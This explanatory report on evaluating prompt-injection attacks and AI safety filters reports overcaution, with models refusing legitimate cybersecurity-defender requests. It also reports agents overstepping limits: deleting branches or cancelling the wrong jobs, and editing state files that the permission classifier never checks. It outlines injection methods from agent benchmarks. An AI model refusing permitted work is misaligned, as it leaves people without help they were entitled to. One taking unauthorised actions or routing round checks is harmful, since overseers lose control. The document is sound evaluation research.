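If an attack works through a special tool, the baseline should keep that tool available. In Agent Security Bench, the injected instruction tells the agent to use a harmful tool, often with a revealing name such as DNSPoisoning. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gave these tools neutral names such as DNSConfiguration. When only runs without any refusal were counted, the attack success rate rose by 11.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.2 for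 Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the rise might come from agents choosing a plausible tool for the user's own task. Runs with the renamed tool but no injected instruction would show how often that happens.

Repeating the baseline shows how much it varies by chance. Karamchandani and colleagues also tested MCPTox, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool descriptions. Two of their test conditions had identical inputs, yet GPT-5-mini's attack success rates in them differed by 2.1 percentage points, with 609 runs in each. A difference of that size between an attack and its baseline would be weak evidence that the attack had an effect.

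### Known successes

A positive control can test whether the system can produce a success and whether the scorer detects it. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) note in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that AgentDojo also runs each injection task on its own, as if the user had requested it, so the agent should try to carry out the attacker's goal. If the check still reports failure, either the agent can't do the task or the check fails to detect that it was done.

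Without this control, incompetence can look like resistance to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. One likely reason is that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when they try to follow the injected instructions. A 5% ASR is much weaker evidence of resistance for an agent that completes the injection tasks only 10% of the time when asked directly than for one that completes them 95% of the time.

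AgentDojo's injection tasks also come with correct sequences of tool calls. Replaying one and applying the check tests the scorer alone, because no model is involved that could fail the task.

For a judge that reads text, the control should be a set of stored responses that people have confirmed as successes. Rerunning a previously successful attack isn't a reliable substitute. In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) kept a malicious skill in their test set only after a judge had confirmed that it made an agent misbehave. In later tests on the model GLM-5 with no guard, those skills succeeded in only 48% of runs on one part of the set and 61% on another. A scorer could have been right to report failure in all the remaining runs.

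Disagreements between judges show why the scorer must also be tested on known successes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison in which a scorer that matches fixed phrases gave one jailbreak an ASR of 0% on every model, while another judge gave it up to 43% on GPT models. In a second comparison, switching judges reversed the ranking of two Claude models.

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
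|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

A reader can't tell from the ASRs alone which judge is right. Testing the rule-based judge on known successes from both models would show whether it misses Haiku's, and testing the ChatGPT judge on confirmed failures would show whether it flags too many of them as successes.

Evaluators can use the same stored responses to test whether irrelevant features affect the scorer's verdicts. HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, found that attack success rates fell when models wrote longer responses. Extra text at the end seldom makes a harmful answer harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rates vary with length. An evaluator can add several harmless paragraphs to a response from a known successful attack and see whether the verdict changes.

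MCPTox comes with labelled results but no scorer, so Karamchandani and colleagues wrote one and checked it against both known successes and known failures. On 203 cases, its TPR was 95.3% and its FPR 0.7%. These figures measure agreement with the published labels, which may contain errors. The 203 cases were selected from the benchmark's 1,348 because the scorer needs a sign of the attack that doesn't appear in the user's legitimate request. That requirement helps to avoid the fault in Shaw's tool-name rule, but it leaves the scorer untested on most of the benchmark.

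### Successes that attack-free runs cannot check

Some scoring errors occur only when an attack is present, so the evaluator also has to read a sample of the attacked runs that the scorer counted as successes. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) did this for Fides, a system that tracks whether an agent's data comes from a trusted source and blocks risky actions when it doesn't. They describe three types of successful AgentDojo attack that they don't consider real prompt injections.

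AgentDojo's check for one Slack injection has a scoring error. The injection tells the agent to invite a new user, and the check tests only whether the agent called the invitation tool, so it reported a success even when Fides had stopped the call from executing. Runs without an injection would probably never reveal this error, because the agent would have no reason to attempt the invitation. A better test is a stored run in which the agent calls the tool but no invitation is sent, which the check should score as a failed attack.

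The other two types involve disagreement about what counts as an attack. In one, the injection makes the agent create a calendar event with no other participants, which Fides allows because it leaks nothing. In the other, the agent repeats the attacker's recommendation of a place to visit but takes no action. The attacker got what they asked for in both cases, and a user might reasonably object to either. Costa and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since their claim that Fides stops every injection in the benchmark depends on excluding these cases. An evaluator with such an interest should publish the count under the benchmark's rule alongside the revised count.

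Their study also exposes errors in the checks for user tasks. One planner they tested hides the content of tool results from the model. By their classification, every travel task requires information hidden in this way, so the planner should have solved none of them. When it used GPT-4o, AgentDojo's checks counted 43% of the travel tasks as solved. Costa and colleagues attribute such results to incomplete checks, lucky guesses and tasks where doing nothing is correct. In one banking task, for example, the model had to find the price of a New Year's gift and guessed correctly because only one payment was dated 1 January. Running a system that can't do a task is therefore a good way to test whether a scorer wrongly counts the task as solved.

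Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. Karamchandani and colleagues found a refusal in 5% to 28% of its scored successes. They therefore calculated a second ASR that excludes any run with a refusal.

| | Harmful tool called | Harmful tool called and no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 47.6% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.0% | 20.9% |

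The stricter rule reduces the gap between the two models from about 25 points to 16. Either rule can be appropriate. A later refusal doesn't help if one call to the tool does irreversible damage, but it matters if the question is whether the agent went along with the attacker. The choice of rule can also change a conclusion. When Karamchandani and colleagues made only the tool descriptions more neutral, Haiku's ASR rose by 3.3 points under the first rule and fell by 1.2 under the second, a change small enough to be due to chance.

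Human audits can show which way a judge tends to err. In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang and colleagues compared human verdicts with those of two judges, one used to build the set of malicious skills and one used for the final evaluation. Balanced agreement was 94% for the first and 98% for the second. In every disagreement, the judge had reported a success and the human had not, so the judges' errors in the audited runs made the attacks look more effective than they were.

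Even when agreement is high, a noticeable share of success verdicts can be wrong. If "balanced" means the audit gave equal weight to each judge's success and failure verdicts, then 12% of the first judge's success verdicts and 4% of the second's were wrong. At 12%, about 25 of the 206 malicious skills might never have worked. An audit report should therefore give the number of false successes and false failures, with a denominator for each, as well as the overall agreement.

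The study's benign tasks would not have revealed these errors, because the evaluators scored them only for whether the agent completed the user's task. Each malicious skill began as a harmless one, so the evaluators could easily obtain the missing baseline by running the original skill and asking the judge whether the behaviour targeted by the attack occurred. This check would be most informative for vague targets, such as running unnecessary commands, which an agent might do with any skill.

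### What to do when the baseline is high

If the baseline is high, the evaluator should read the flagged runs before using the baseline in any calculation, to decide whether each flag came from a harmless request, a scorer error or real misbehaviour. Each needs a different fix.

The evaluator should remove harmless requests from both the attacked and unattacked sets, or rewrite them and run both sets again. Suppose a set has 100 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. Without a jailbreak, the model answers 5 of the harmful requests and all the harmless ones, so the baseline is 65 in 160, or 41%. With a jailbreak, it answers 50 of the harmful requests.

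| Requests answered under the jailbreak | Observed ASR | Attack's own effect, all 160 requests | Attack's own effect, 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful, 60 harmless | 69% | 47% | 47% |
| 50 harmful, 45 harmless | 59% | 32% | 47% |

The last two columns use Abbott's correction for behaviour that occurs without an attack. The correction is accurate for the full set only if the jailbreak leaves the harmless answers intact. If the jailbreak garbles some of them, as the translation attack did to many of Vicuna's responses, the correction counts those answers as failed attacks, even though the requests were harmless. Removing the 60 harmless requests gives 47% in both cases.

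The decision to remove a request should depend on its wording and the written policy, not on whether it succeeded at baseline. Suppose that 100 truly harmful requests each succeed 20% of the time without a jailbreak. Deleting those that succeed on the first attempt leaves about 80 requests with an apparent baseline of zero. The next attempt would still succeed on about 20% of them, so a jailbreak with no effect would appear to raise the success rate from zero to about 20%. The deletion would also hide that the model complies with some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

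If the scorer is at fault, the evaluator should fix it and rescore the stored runs from both sets. The evaluator should also repeat the positive control, because a stricter scorer may miss real successes. Rescoring is possible only if the evaluator has kept the full transcripts and final states. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

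Once the requests and scorer are sound, any remaining baseline is mostly the system's own behaviour, and the evaluator should report it as a finding about the system. The evaluator should correct the ASR only after this, adjusting for the scorer's remaining errors and for what the system does without an attack, using a baseline with the same number of attempts as the attack.

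## False positives once a detector is in use

An FPR of 1% looks tolerable in a test where half the runs contain an attack. In deployment, attacks may occur in only one run in a thousand, or even less often. Most of the detector's alarms will then be false, even if its TPR and FPR are the same as in the test. The table shows how quickly the PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) falls as attacks become rarer, for a detector with a TPR of 90% that monitors 100,000 runs.

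| Share of runs with an attack | Attacks caught | False alarms at 1% FPR | PPV at 1% FPR | PPV at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% |

In the lower rows, the number of false alarms hardly changes because almost every run is benign, but there are fewer attacks for the detector to catch. If one run in 10,000 contains an attack, the FPR would have to be about 0.009% for half the alarms to be correct. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 33,000 benign runs with no flags to support a claim that the FPR is that low.

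### The base-rate argument

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day. If an intrusion affects about ten records, that amounts to 100,000 events a day, of which perhaps two are intrusions. Even a detector that catches both needs an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. Lowering the TPR to 70% reduces the PPV only to 58%, but raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces it to about 2%.

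At that FPR, the site would have about 100 false alarms a day. One person could perhaps investigate them all, but Axelsson expected the security officer to soon stop caring. He cites studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggest that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. No one had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the problem remains and that people still don't appreciate how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempts that didn't lead to a compromise, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business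 reason.

The PPV of those alerts is 0.01% if the centre wants to detect only successful attacks, but about 27% if it wants to detect attempts too. An operator should decide which of these to detect before concluding that a detector produces too many false alarms.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts, and some stop paying close attention. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with automated checks. It allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder, and sends everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, to a classifier.

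The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same input at length and makes the final decision. The classifier mainly targets overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches of a code repository after a vague request to clean up. A case therefore counts as positive if the action is dangerous, whether or not an attacker caused it.

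Anthropic tested the classifier on three separate populations. The intervals below are Wilson intervals that treat the cases as independent. The 17% is 9 misses out of 52.

| Population | Cases | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | FPR | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | FNR | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
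| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | FNR | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false positives but lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. For overeager actions, Youden's J falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83, while the likelihood ratio rises from 11 to about 200. If one call in 1,000 were overeager, the PPV would rise from about 1% to 17%, so five out of six blocks would still be wrong.

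The 17% is the least certain of the three final rates. An employee had denied each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so the classifier may miss a larger share of new ones. The synthetic set is much larger, but it covers only one kind of harm, and its lower miss rate doesn't apply to overeager deletions.

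The FPR has a precise interval, but its denominator is unclear. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the employees' calls were benign. If it assumed so, some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct. It also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If they do, the FPR on the commands the classifier checks is higher than 0.4%.

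### From calls to sessions

The 0.4% false-positive rate is per tool call, and a coding session can contain hundreds of calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 100 benign calls is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. With the first stage alone, the chance would be 59% after ten calls.

When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the denial and the reason for it, and looks for a safer way to do the task. Auto mode hands control back to the user only after three consecutive denials or 20 in total. In headless mode, where no user is present, it ends the process at that point. Anthropic therefore says a false positive usually leads to a single retry. If every false block ended the session, auto mode would cut short a third of the sessions with 100 checked calls.

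At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of three independent false blocks in a row is about one in 16 million. But the blocks may not be independent, because the agent may retry with a similar command that triggers the same rule. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of new commands and, after each such block, has a 50% chance of blocking each of the next two attempts. Nearly 10% of sessions with 100 commands would then reach three denials in a row. An evaluator should therefore measure how many benign sessions reach the three-denial limit, because that number can't be calculated from the per-call rate alone.

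### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode and found a false-negative rate of 81.0% and a false-positive rate of 19.8%. They stress that these rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's production figures, because they built the test around deliberately ambiguous requests.

The 128 requests ask the agent to delete old code branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or delete stored files. In each case, the authorised targets sit next to very similar unauthorised ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812 when the same system also has a job for ticket 4819. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them (56%) were unsafe. Ordinary coding sessions rarely involve targets this similar, so the 19.8% is closer to a rate on look-alikes than to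 a rate on recorded use.

The labels also come from different sources. Anthropic identified dangerous actions from employees' objections and later reviews. Ji and colleagues mechanically derived the authorised targets from each request, then had Claude Opus judge whether each action stayed within them. A human annotator agreed with 44 of 50 verdicts.

The same block can count as an error under one approach but not the other. Anthropic instructs its classifier to be strict about consent, so "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not authorisation. Some of the stress test's requests mention only that a stale job "could use attention". If the agent tries to cancel exactly that job and the classifier stops it, the block may follow Anthropic's policy but counts as a false positive in the stress test.

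Much of the high FNR comes from actions the classifier never checked. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often edited the project files that recorded the state of the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode allows such edits without checking them, so all 51 unsafe ones went through. On the 160 actions the classifier did check, the FNR was still 70.3%, and the FPR was 31.9%.

The counts for each type of task allow a comparison of the two block rates.

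| Task | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) | 0.36 |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.03 |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | −0.08 |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | −0.18 |
| All | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) | −0.01 |

Overall, a block gave no information about whether an action was safe. The detector was useful for recognising unauthorised job cancellations, though this doesn't show in the total. Two of the rows contain only four safe or four unsafe actions, too few for a meaningful J.

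Ji and colleagues also counted whole tasks, and found that the agent completed 59% of the service-restart tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 44% without permission checks. They attribute the gain to the classifier blocking unauthorised restarts, but they count only one correct block in this group, so most of the gain probably has another cause, such as chance variation between the runs.

### The evidence for the new default

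In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that Anthropic later extended this to every plan. The August announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), contains substantial new evidence about detection but no new false-positive rate.

In the main experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the evaluators replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). In 800 cases only auto mode stopped the command, and in 6 cases only the tester did, so the difference can't plausibly be due to chance.

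Claude Code users in general reject about 3% of permission prompts, compared with the testers' 13.6%, so the testers probably had a small ability to recognise danger. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from other people doing real work and includes some justified rejections. Auto mode's 89% has no control from the same experiment. Running the classifier on the ordinary prompts from the same sessions would have provided one.

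A new FPR would also help to interpret an improvement in the classifier's miss rate. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier, Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository is public, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Better context could reduce misses without causing more false blocks, but a classifier could also miss fewer attacks because it blocks more actions overall.

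The closest thing to a new false-positive figure comes from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a denial. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But the figure combines correct and false blocks, and Anthropic doesn't give the proportion of each. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, false blocks alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked calls.

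### Guards that stop attacks and lose work

An agent that can't recover from a false block leaves work unfinished. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares defences for a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | ASR | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
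| Prompt-injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.8% | 73.1% | 56.3% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |

The detector and the tool filter stop attacks about equally well, but the detector halves the number of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. It also leaves the user with fewer completed tasks under attack than no defence at all. The sanitizer, which removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs and passes on the rest, stops every attack at a much lower cost. (Bhagwatkar and colleagues developed the sanitizer and the minimizer themselves.)

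A benchmark that measures only attacks can't show this difference. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the detector also reduced attacks on the InjecAgent benchmark, but InjecAgent uses fixed tool calls and doesn't measure completed tasks. They could only suspect from their other results that the detector had prevented some legitimate tasks from being completed there too.

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, reports that the System-1 guard, which led the agent to complete ten fewer legitimate tasks on AgentDojo, caused a similar loss on LivePI, another prompt-injection test. Adding this fast first-stage guard reduced unwanted tool requests only from 29 to 26 of 165, while completed tasks fell from 136 to 118. The agent completed fewer tasks even though the guard's scores separated attacks from other inputs almost perfectly on LivePI.

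Lost utility and FPR are related, but neither can replace the other. If a task needs five tool outputs and any false flag makes it fail, an FPR of 13% per output would halve the number of completed tasks, assuming false flags are independent. But an agent may finish a task despite a false flag if it can retry or didn't need the flagged text. A false flag also doesn't reduce utility on a task the agent would have failed anyway.

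A defence can reduce utility without flagging anything. The minimizer, for example, removes information that seems unnecessary from the agent's tool calls, and sometimes removes details that the task requires. Evaluators should therefore report both the false-positive rate, which helps to locate a detector's errors, and the change in completed tasks, which shows how the whole defence affects utility for the user.

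### Refusing legitimate users

Filters on chatbots can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop jailbreaks that extract dangerous information, especially about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations.

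*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this refusal rate and a 23% increase in computing costs had limited the filters' usefulness. The new version flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial alongside the live service. If the two studies counted comparable units, flags fell from about 3,800 to 500 per million exchanges. Better classifiers made this possible without a loss of protection. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

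Both rates are averages over all traffic, and the false flags may fall mostly on a few groups of users. If the 0.05% were all questions about chemistry and biology, and such questions made up 1% of traffic, the filter would flag 5% of them. A biologist could find the filter very disruptive while most other people never encountered it.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that shortly after the release of Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model. Fable 5 answered normally when the journalist tried again later. One question can't establish a false-positive rate, but it shows that the filter could flag a harmless question. A results table should also list the rates of switches and refusals in separate columns, because a switch to a weaker model is a smaller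 loss than a refusal.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from a group that depends on sensitive information. It analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 291 (12.2%). The refusal rate was 43.8% for making systems more secure, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for analysing logs. If refusals were independent, an automated defender that needed help with both securing systems and analysing malware would get it 37% of the time.

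Requests in which the students said they had permission were refused more often (21.8%) than other requests (11.6%). When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to remove these statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because a model can answer a request it refused the first time. Resending the refused requests unchanged would have shown how much.

The 12.2% is also less precise than it looks. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and the paper's total includes vague answers as well as explicit refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale, the company behind the study, describes the same 12.2% as outright refusals only. The models date from 2024, so the rate may not apply to current ones. Every request was legitimate, so the study has a benign control but no attacked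 runs to compare it with, and it can't show how well the models distinguish defenders from attackers.

### When more false positives are worth it

A missed attack and a false alarm seldom cost the same. With π for the prevalence of attacks or dangerous actions, the expected cost per case is

π × FNR × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false positive

Without the second of its two stages, auto mode's classifier would catch another 10.4% of overeager actions but wrongly block another 8.1% of benign ones. If one call in 1,000 is overeager, removing the second stage is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block wastes one minute, a miss would have to lose more than 13 hours of work, which deleting a production database could easily do.

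This calculation assumes that every false block does the same amount of harm, however many there are. With an FPR of 8.5%, a session would reach auto mode's limit of 20 denials after about 235 benign calls, and the user would have to approve actions by hand again. Some users would avoid the checks altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in the mode that bypasses permissions, where the classifier can't catch anything.

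*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious commands, nevertheless argues that sifting through extra false positives is better than missing a real attack. Its detector produced far more false positives than expected because malicious commands were so rare. Accepting them works if there are enough analysts to read every alert carefully. Otherwise, Axelsson's objection applies, and the extra alerts may cause analysts to miss attacks that the detector caught.

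The case for a strict filter is strongest when a miss could lead to many deaths. Suppose one conversation in 10 million would give someone crucial help with a biological weapon. If a stricter filter stopped half of these conversations but refused another 0.3% of harmless ones, it would refuse about 60,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one it stopped. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass killing, but the benefit would be much smaller if the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere.

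Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can use models without safeguards, so refusals in cybersecurity mainly burden defenders, who may then fail to stop a real attack. The argument is weaker for a model with unusual abilities, such as Fable 5, which is based on a model, Mythos, that Anthropic had kept from the general public because of its hacking skills. Attackers would have more difficulty finding a substitute for Fable 5. But defenders would also have more to gain from using it, so refusing them could do more harm.

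Developers can sometimes avoid this choice by making each false positive less disruptive. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier flagged about 10% of traffic. Refusing that much traffic would be intolerable, but a flag only sent the exchange to a more accurate classifier. The extra flags used some computing time, and users were refused only if the second classifier agreed.
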